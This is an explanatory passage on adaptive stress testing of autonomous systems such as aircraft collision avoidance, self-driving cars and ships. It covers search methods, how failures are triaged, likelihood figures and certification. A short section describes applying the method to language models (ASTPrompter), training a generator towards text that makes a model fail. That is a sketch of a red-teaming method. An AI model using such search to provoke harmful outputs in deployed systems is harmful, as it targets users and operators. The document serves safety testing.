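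The table gives the average number of aircraft per run that came into conflict with another, over 200 runs.

| Aircraft controlled by the tester | Trained network | Random actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 |

The network's lead nearly disappeared with five aircraft, where a shared policy should be most useful. Five aircraft changing speed at random may already cause most of the conflicts possible in this traffic. However, when ten more aircraft also lost communication and held their speed, the network again caused clearly more conflicts, 13.12 against 9.27.

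Guo and colleagues also split the search into two levels. The upper level uses Bayesian optimisation to choose the minimum airspeed and whether the tester controls one, two or five aircraft before each run. The lower level then flies those aircraft. The best combination found by the upper level averaged 7.00 aircraft in conflict, compared with 4.80 for the best random one.

That baseline is weak, since random actions with five aircraft averaged 5.20 in the first experiment. The trained network's 5.30 is a fairer comparison, and it suggests that choosing the settings added about a third. Even this may overstate the gain, because 7.00 is the best result among many attempts. The reward depends only on how close the aircraft come, not on how probable their behaviour is, so the search is falsification, although it is called AST.

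### Returning to promising moments

Most of the searches so far need a measure of how close a run came to failing. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) considers how to search without one. If every safe run receives the same penalty, only the log-probability is left to guide the search, and it tends to lead away from failures because it rewards ordinary behaviour.

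They adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm known for its results on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must complete several tasks before earning any reward. It repeats four steps:

1. The algorithm keeps a pool of moments it has reached, called cells, each with the disturbances that led there.
2. It picks a cell at random, favouring cells with a high estimated value and those it has rarely visited.
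3. It restarts the simulator and replays the stored disturbances to return to that moment.
4. It tries random disturbances from there and stores any new cells. If it reaches a known cell with a better score than before, it replaces the stored path.

The algorithm values a cell by its best continuation so far, whereas the tree search used for ACAS X uses the average of all continuations. One failure found by chance among many safe runs therefore has more influence on where the algorithm searches next.

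The original algorithm defines each cell by the state of the game, which a black-box simulator does not expose. Koren and Kochenderfer use only the step number and a rounded version of the latest disturbance, so the number of cells grows in proportion to the length of the run instead of exponentially. If the disturbance has six components, each rounded to one of three levels, a 50-step run has 729 × 50 = 36,450 cells, compared with about 10¹⁴³ complete sequences.

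This puts very different situations in the same cell. For example, a pedestrian who turned back at the first second and one who kept walking share a cell at the third second if they receive similar disturbances then. The algorithm keeps only the history with the better score, so it may discard the one that could have led to a collision.

The experiment used the pedestrian crossing again. In the medium and hard scenarios, the pedestrian starts 6 metres from the middle of the car's lane, so a collision requires unusual behaviour. The reward in these scenarios does not depend on the distance between pedestrian and car. The hard scenario divides the same five seconds into 100 steps instead of 50. According to Koren and Kochenderfer, Go-Explore found collisions in scenarios where tree search and deep reinforcement learning found none.

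For a crossing, an engineer would put the distance back into the reward, which was enough for the other two methods in earlier tests. Go-Explore is more useful for systems that have no obvious measure of a near miss. But it depends on exact replay, so it cannot test software that makes its own random choices.

### Moving failures from a cheap simulator to an expensive one

Go-Explore's second phase uses the backward algorithm to improve the failures that the search has found. The algorithm trains a neural network starting at the end of a known path and working back towards its beginning. Koren and Kochenderfer report that the algorithm also improved failures found by tree search and deep reinforcement learning.

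*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation* uses the backward algorithm to save time on a slow, detailed simulator. The tester first finds a failure in a fast, simplified simulator. This failure often does not carry over exactly. For example, a car that brakes slightly earlier in the detailed simulator may just miss the pedestrian. Training in the detailed simulator therefore begins 10 steps before the end of the original failure path, where the network has only a few disturbances to correct. Each time the network causes a failure, the starting point moves back 4 steps, until the network can cause a failure from the beginning of the path.

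Some failures in the simplified simulator are artefacts of its simplifications. The algorithm rejects a path if the starting point moves back five times in a row without a failure. This check should reject many artefacts early, while the runs are still short.

The study compared an approach that uses a simplified simulator with running deep reinforcement learning directly in the detailed one. The simplified simulator used longer time steps, rounded all quantities to one decimal place, or left out the tracker that smooths the car's measurements.

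| What the fast simulator simplifies | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Fast steps needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps | 44,800 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Precision | 46,800 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| Tracker | 44,800 | 2,750 | 112,000 |

These figures are for a network already trained in the fast simulator. A network trained from scratch needed 13,320 to 19,760 detailed steps, so in all three cases most of the saving came from the copied path and the rest from reusing the network.

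In the tracker case, the method saves 42,050 detailed steps but uses 112,000 fast ones, so it reduces total computing time only if a fast step takes less than about 38 per cent as long as a detailed one. In the precision case, the limit is about 77 per cent. Industrial simulators probably meet this condition easily, since their detailed steps run complete sensor models and driving software.

In these three cases, the "detailed" simulator was the simple crossing with small changes. The study also included a proof of concept on NVIDIA's DriveSim, an industrial simulator. The main risk is missing a failure that the fast simulator cannot represent. For example, if the fast simulator has no laser scanner, no path copied from it will direct the search towards a failure in which the scanner loses sight of a pedestrian behind a parked van.

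### Learning where failures are likely

Yang and colleagues predict failures with a surrogate model, a network that substitutes for the simulator and needs less computation. They explain that such a model is hard to train because failures are rare. If one run in a million fails, a model that always predicts "safe" is right 99.9999 per cent of the time but never predicts a failure. They therefore train the network on batches with equal numbers of failures and safe runs.

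The program draws a situation at random from the natural distribution and, one time in five, tests it immediately. Otherwise it keeps drawing until the model predicts a failure probability above one half. The random tests are meant to catch failures that the model does not predict.

In one environment, three software-controlled predators fail if they do not catch their prey in time. After 150,000 tests, 24.8 per cent of the situations that the model flagged were real failures, up from 5.8 per cent, so the program wasted fewer tests. But the share of all failures that the model flagged fell from 55.5 to 24.0 per cent, so more of them lay outside the region the program favoured.

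When tests are scarce, Yang and colleagues keep three trained models and mainly adjust how much weight each one gets. In an environment where three agents must reach landmarks without colliding, this gave an average precision of 0.541 after 10,000 tests, compared with 0.213 for retraining a single model. However, one of the three models had already been trained on data from the agent under test, and it scored 0.668 by itself. The experiment therefore shows that the method can pick out the right model among three, but not how well it would work on a new system that none of the models fits.

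Human judgements of danger can also guide the search. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) tested a highway driving policy by giving commands to the eight nearest vehicles. With five possible commands for each vehicle, there are 390,625 combinations per step, and there was no good model of how probable each one is. People labelled moments from simulated runs as dangerous or safe, and a neural network learned to predict their labels. Tree search then received a reward at every step for moments that the network predicted to be dangerous. When the prediction was uncertain, the reward depended more on the distance to the vehicle ahead.

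Du and Driggs-Campbell compared this reward with one based on that distance alone. In one starting configuration, the median share of unsafe moments in a failing run rose from 21 to 32 per cent, as judged by a separate set of driving-safety rules. Because all of these runs ended in failure, the figure measures how dangerous they were, not how quickly the search found them. This reward contains no probabilities either, and it cannot favour a danger that the people who labelled the moments did not recognise.

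Dense reinforcement learning, published in *Nature* in 2023, applies a similar idea to training by learning only from safety-critical moments, which directly reduces the noise problem. In the linear model from the previous section, finding a rough direction takes about as many runs as there are disturbances. If only 10 of 300 disturbances occur at critical moments and the algorithm ignores the others, it needs about 10 runs for each adjustment instead of 300. The result depends on the rule used to identify critical moments. A lane change that looks harmless may block the only escape route ten seconds later, and a rule based on immediate danger would leave it out.

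### Gradients and diffusion models

A tester who can look inside the simulator can calculate which way to change every disturbance at once. Corso and colleagues note in their survey that giving up the black-box assumption lets a tester use gradients of the robustness, the temporal-logic measure of how close a run came to breaking a requirement. In a differentiable simulator, where gradients can be calculated through every part, one forward run and one backward pass give the effect of all 300 disturbances in an encounter.

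Many safety systems make abrupt decisions that gradients describe poorly. Collision-avoidance software, for example, either issues an instruction to climb or issues none. A tiny change in the other aircraft's path usually doesn't affect that decision, so the gradient doesn't show that a slightly larger change would reverse it. Following gradients also leads the search to a failure near the starting guess, which may be neither the most likely failure nor the only one. Starting from many different guesses can reduce this problem.

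A diffusion model can generate a complete sequence of disturbances instead of choosing them one step at a time. It learns to turn random noise into a realistic sequence through a series of small corrections. It can learn to combine many small errors that must act together to cause a failure, which random draws almost never do in high dimensions.

In the commercial truck test, a diffusion model caused far fewer collisions than AST, but the collisions were much more probable. It is a better choice when plausible failures matter more than a high crash rate, as long as the tester can run all the simulations it needs. Because the model learns from the most dangerous runs found so far, it can still miss a type of failure unlike any of them.

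### Language models as a test of the claim

Text seems to be an extreme case of a search space that is too large. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of 20 tokens. Changing a single word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Nearly all of those inputs are gibberish, so the tester does not have to search them evenly. ASTPrompter, which applies AST to language models, starts from a pretrained model that already writes plausible text. Training only has to shift that model towards text that causes failures. The pretrained model can also supply the probability of each sentence, which AST needs. Engineers often have to guess the equivalent probabilities for pedestrians and sensors.

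The tester can also limit the search to a short list of changes. Suppose a language model plans a car's route, and the tester may make one of eight changes to its instructions, which applies for the whole run. If the planner responds deterministically, eight simulations cover every possibility from one starting position, but the search is this easy because it leaves out almost everything that could go wrong.

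Both approaches are evidence against the claim that no method can make a high-dimensional search feasible, but not against the weaker claim that uninformed random search fails when many inputs must act together. The pretrained model draws on knowledge from an enormous amount of text, and no equivalent exists for the sensor errors of a new aircraft. Relying on the model to determine which text is plausible also limits the test, because users may write text to which it assigns a very low probability.

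### What each method may miss

| Remedy | What it shrinks | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| One error shared by several sensors | Number of disturbances | Failures that need different errors |
| Latent space of a generator | Size of the input | Images that the generator cannot draw |
| Solving pairs of vehicles | Number of states and combinations | Crashes that need several other vehicles |
| One policy for many aircraft | Choices per decision | Failures that need close coordination |
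| Choosing settings before the run | Range of conditions | Failures outside the chosen settings |
| Go-Explore | Number of stored histories | Failures that need a discarded history |
| Backward algorithm | Steps in the expensive simulator | Failures that the cheap simulator cannot represent |
| Surrogate model | Number of wasted tests | Failures unlike those it has learned |
| Expert-labelled moments | Time spent on harmless behaviour | Dangers that people do not recognise |
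| Dense reinforcement learning | Number of moments used in training | Early causes that look harmless |
| Differentiable simulator | Runs needed to find a direction | Abrupt decisions and distant failures |
| Diffusion model | Search among implausible sequences | Failure types absent from early runs |
| Pretrained language model | Search among meaningless text | Inputs that the model considers implausible |
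| Short menu of changes | Number of possible tests | Everything not on the menu |

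## Judging whether a found failure matters and when testing is enough

A stress test produces a list of failures, usually with the seeds or disturbances that cause each one and a log-density. Some come from faults in the simulator, some are accidents that no system could have prevented, and many repeat each other. Engineers can save work by checking them in a fixed order. They first replay each failure, then ask whether the system could have avoided it and whether the probability model is credible for that case. They then group the repeats and confirm the remaining failures in a better simulator or on hardware.

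### Replaying the failure

Running the stored seeds again should produce the same failure at the same second. If it doesn't, the simulator contains randomness that the search does not control, and the engineer has to find it before relying on the results. The replay also shows whether the run was a real failure or only met a badly written definition of one.

Seeds reliably reproduce a failure only on the software version where it was found. Lee and colleagues ran their ordinary stress tests on version 0.8.5 of the ACAS X library and their comparison with TCAS on version 0.10.3. The same seeds can produce different manoeuvres on a new version, so a failure that disappears when they are replayed may still occur under slightly different disturbances.

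If the simulator accepts disturbances directly, the engineer can also reset them to their averages one at a time and rerun the encounter. If the outcome doesn't change, that disturbance was irrelevant and can stay at its average. The resulting path is easier to explain and, under a bell-curve model, more probable.

### Could the system have avoided it?

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that AST tends to find collisions the car could not have prevented, such as a pedestrian running into a stationary car. Engineers can learn little from these collisions because no change to the driving software would have prevented them.

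One way to check whether a failure was avoidable is to keep everyone else's movements fixed and look for any action by the system that would have prevented it. A car at 11.2 metres per second that brakes at 0.7 g needs about 9.1 metres to stop, so if a pedestrian steps out 6 metres ahead, it cannot stop in time. But a car that had already slowed to 7 metres per second would stop in 3.6 metres. Whether the collision was avoidable therefore depends on how early the engineer expects the car to act.

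Comparison with a second system can also show whether a failure was avoidable. If TCAS succeeds in an encounter where ACAS X fails, a better response existed, provided the pilots' later manoeuvres in the two simulations are similar enough to compare.

### Formal rules of responsibility

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules designed so that no collisions would occur if everyone followed them. After a collision, RSS holds a road user responsible if they failed to respond properly once the situation became dangerous. For two road users moving in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

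d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B,

or zero if this is negative. Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the one behind and the one in front, ρ is the response time, and a is the greatest acceleration allowed during that time. The one behind must brake at b or harder, and the one in front can brake at B at most.

Corso and colleagues set ρ to zero because their simulated car reacts without delay, and set b to 0.7 g. For a car approaching a pedestrian walking straight across the road, v₂ is zero and d is the 9.1-metre stopping distance. A response time of half a second, with their value of 0.1 g for a, would raise d to about 15.7 metres. They warn industrial users to choose these settings carefully, because the settings affect which failures the search finds.

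A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance, about 2 metres for a pedestrian walking towards the car at 1.4 metres per second. RSS requires a response only when both distances are too short, and the response depends on which became too short last. The car must brake if that was the distance along the road, but if it was the sideways distance, the car only has to stop moving sideways, so a car keeping to its lane already complies.

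To use RSS in the search, Corso and colleagues calculate f, the fraction of time steps at which the car responded improperly. A collision counts as a failure only if f exceeds a chosen threshold. Runs that end in any other way receive a penalty based on f instead of the distance to the pedestrian. As printed, the penalty grows with f, which would discourage the search from provoking bad driving, but the accompanying text implies the opposite sign.

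They trained one policy with the ordinary reward and one with the RSS reward, then drew 1,000 runs from each. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and for more than a quarter of the time steps in most of them. In one example, the car did not stop for a pedestrian in front of it because of sensor noise. These results show that the search found the kind of collision the RSS reward favors, but they are not independent evidence that those collisions were more useful, because RSS supplied both the reward and the measure of success.

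Filtering by responsibility can hide failures that a good driver would have avoided. Suppose a pedestrian walks steadily towards the road and comes within 2 metres of the car's path when the car is 8 metres away. The sideways distance became too short after the distance ahead did, so under these settings RSS does not require any action from a car that stays in its lane. A careful driver would have seen the pedestrian coming and slowed down several seconds earlier.

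In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS performed as intended, but the accident underlines the need for ACAS Xr, a version of ACAS X that extends collision avoidance to helicopters. An accident can therefore call for a technical response even when the existing system worked correctly, so engineers should use responsibility to decide which failures to examine first and keep the others in a separate list instead of deleting them.

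### Is the probability model credible there?

A probability model can describe ordinary behaviour well and still be wrong about the unusual behaviour that a stress test selects. In each of the American airspace models, one part generates the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and another generates how they change from one second to the next. The models are based on nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States, but even that much data may contain few examples of a pilot who turns hard and dives at the same moment. Katz and colleagues note that for new types of aircraft there may be too little data to fit a model, so engineers have to rely on expert judgement.

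This check matters for the RSS experiment, in which the car failed to stop. The search could only set each sensor error between 0 and 1, so the errors could not cancel out over time. Before changing the driving software, an engineer would want to know whether the real sensor can be wrong in the same direction for that long.

If the disturbances have been saved, an engineer can check how much the ranking of failures depends on the disturbance model without running more simulations. The engineer can recalculate each path's probability density with a wider spread, or with sensor errors that persist from one step to the next. A failure that ranks near the top under every reasonable model deserves attention first.

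### Grouping repeats

The failures a search finds may all have the same cause. Corso and colleagues tested this in a scenario with two cars approaching a crossing and a pedestrian on each side. They collected the 25 best failures from a tree search, first using the ordinary reward and then adding a bonus for failures that differed from those already found.

They measure the difference between two paths by dividing each into the same number of segments and averaging the distances between the centres of matching segments. The bonus is proportional to the new path's average difference from the best failures so far.

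| Cause of the failure | Ordinary reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| The front car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| A pedestrian gets too close to the front car | 25 | 15 |
| The second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the same number of iterations, the search with the bonus found two types of failure that were not on the ordinary search's list, and both may point to weaknesses in the driving software. The pedestrians still caused 60 per cent of the failures. The ordinary search may also have found those two types but left them off its list because they scored lower. Each reward was used in only one search, so the exact counts mean little.

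The bonus lets a failure score highly for being different, even if it is not probable. Its score also depends on what the search found before it. An engineer who wants the most likely failure should run the ordinary search as well.

Distance between paths is also an imperfect guide to whether failures share a cause. In the TCAS failure where two aircraft met almost head-on, they crossed in altitude three times. In another failure that Lee and colleagues describe, the aircraft approached at right angles while both descended. The paths look very different, but the sequence of crossings and a reversed instruction is much the same, so a designer would probably treat the two failures as one problem. Lee and colleagues mention an automated method for grouping larger collections of failures.

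### Confirming the failure outside the original simulator

A failure may exist only because the simulator simplifies something. The backward algorithm can help reproduce it in a more detailed simulator. If neither the original disturbances nor nearby ones reproduce it, the engineer should find out which difference between the simulators is responsible before dismissing the failure, since the detailed simulator can be wrong too.

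Flight tests cannot include an NMAC, but they can check the parts of the simulation that the failure depends on, such as how quickly an aircraft starts to climb. The scripted flights for ACAS X served partly to correct and validate the simulation tools. They also produced pilot feedback and, even after years of simulation, revealed several performance problems. A later nine-month evaluation in normal operations led to further changes in the traffic alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

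### What a likelihood figure means

One of the near mid-air collisions (NMACs) between two aircraft has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which Lee and colleagues call an "unnormalized measure" of likelihood. A density must be multiplied by the size of a range of outcomes to give a probability, so this figure does not mean that the encounter happens once in 200 million billion flights.

A path specified in detail by many random numbers is extremely improbable, whether or not it ends in a failure. For example, a number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 has about a 4 per cent chance of falling in the most likely range of width 0.1. The chance that 200 such numbers all do so is about 10⁻²⁸⁰, even though this describes the least eventful flight possible.

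Densities from runs of different lengths are not comparable either. Lee and colleagues describe one TCAS failure at 40 seconds, with a density of 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, as more likely than another at 50 seconds, with a density of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The first density is about 68,000 times the second. But the second path is ten seconds longer, and each extra second adds up to six random numbers. If the engineers had measured all six quantities in units twice as large, the density of each number would double, and the second path's density would grow by a factor of about 10¹⁸ relative to the first. This would reverse the order without any change in how the aircraft flew. Adding or removing a disturbance causes the same problem.

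It is more useful to compare the failure's density with the densities of ordinary random runs of the same scenario and length. If it is lower than all of them, the failure needs unusually large disturbances. If it falls in the middle, the disturbances are of normal size, but the failure may still be rare because they have to occur in a particular pattern. The diffusion model's collisions in the truck test were like this.

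### Find rates and the maritime study

A find rate is the share of searches or test runs that end in a failure, and it depends on the search effort. The 18 per cent find rate for ACAS X therefore can't be used as its accident rate, which has to be estimated with random simulation or importance sampling.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* shows how many choices a single find rate depends on. Its simulated ship has separate modules for the hull, engine, rudder, autopilot and collision avoidance, connected through a standard industrial interface that can hide how each one works. The search controls two other ships and can give each up to five new waypoints, with a turn of at most 30 degrees at each. It chooses a new waypoint only when a ship reaches its current one, which avoids the constant, unrealistic steering that earlier maritime tests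 produced.

The study trained three types of policy on 100 traffic situations, five times each. The figures are the percentages of those situations in which the ship under test collided.

| Policy | Average | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (with memory) | 66.8% | 64% | 69% |
| Same algorithm without memory | 65.2% | 58% | 71% |
| Soft actor-critic | 51.8% | 43% | 57% |

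A lead of 1.6 points is too small to show that memory helped, though it might be expected to help when the modules hide their internal state. The gap to soft actor-critic is much larger than the variation between runs. Training took an average of more than five days per run on 64 processor cores.

None of these percentages is an accident rate. The traffic situations were already encounters, and the other ships had no collision avoidance and were rewarded for steering towards an interception. The study used a penalty for sudden changes of course in place of a probability model fitted to real traffic. It did not report how often random waypoints cause a collision, so it is unclear how much the training added. It also tested the policies on the same 100 situations used to train them.

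The collision-avoidance software was a simple demonstration version with the known weakness of responding to only one ship at a time. The study therefore supports the claim that AST can work through an industrial interface, but provides little evidence of how AST would perform against a mature commercial product.

Its most useful result for engineers came from a small change to the software, which made the ship turn to port instead of starboard to avoid a collision. The recurrent policy's find rate fell from 68 to 19 per cent, mostly because the policy had learned to exploit the old version. After further training with both versions, it caused collisions in 55 per cent of situations. An engineer who compared only the first two numbers might therefore overestimate how much safer the new version was.

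### When a search finds nothing

According to the 2020 survey by Corso and colleagues, a system can be accepted as safe if testing finds no failure after "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances, or if its estimated failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. A search that finds no failures meets neither condition without an argument about what it covered.

In one traffic situation in the maritime study, for example, the ship under test was much faster than the other two. Both the recurrent policy and the version without memory failed to cause a collision, but soft actor-critic, the weakest method on average, found one by turning a ship sharply at a wide angle. In two other situations all three methods failed, according to the study because the other ships were too slow, too far away or on the wrong routes to intercept. That explanation is far better evidence than the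 failed searches, because it gives a reason why no collision was possible.

If n independent random simulations contain no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so supporting a claim of less than one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. No such formula applies to AST, because its runs are neither independent nor drawn from the probability model.

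In a coverage argument for AST, engineers should first state which starting conditions and disturbances the search could use, and explain why they left any out. They should then show that repeated searches with different settings and methods have stopped finding new groups of failures. They can also plant known faults in a copy of the system and count how many the search finds. The ACAS X search passed an informal version of this test when it found a coordination fault that the developers already knew about. Finding planted faults doesn't establish that the search would find other types.

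Testing is enough for a particular decision when this argument holds up and the failure rate, estimated separately, is below the agreed limit. Both need repeating after a significant change to the system. Developers spent 15 months alternately testing and adjusting ACAS X.

### What approval rests on

Lee and colleagues were on the ACAS X validation team, and their reports helped the developers improve the system and assess the remaining risk. They say that understanding the remaining NMACs was important for certification. This work is the clearest contribution of AST to an approved safety system, but it was one part of a much larger body of evidence.

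Katz and colleagues' October 2025 review describes how aircraft equipment is approved. Regulators, manufacturers, pilots' and controllers' unions and aircraft operators first agree on performance standards through committees of RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The design team regularly presents these committees with simulation results on safety and alerts, and the committees also discuss independent evaluations. The US Federal Aviation Administration and the European regulator then issue technical orders based on the standards, and a manufacturer must show that its equipment complies before it can go into a particular type of aircraft.

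Simulation is well established as evidence in aviation, but the main safety measures are rates, such as the risk ratio, and adaptive stress testing (AST) does not provide these rates. Katz and colleagues present stress testing as a way to find weaknesses and guide improvements, and say that it provides no guarantees.

Researchers and regulators also look for problems after a system is approved. They collect the reports that TCAS and ACAS X broadcast whenever either system instructs a pilot to manoeuvre. Engineers can use such data to check whether the situations in a stress test occur in service, and how often.

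The move from the rules in TCAS to the cost table in ACAS X was already a significant step for regulators. Katz and colleagues expect systems with neural networks to need new certification processes that consider the wider system around the network.
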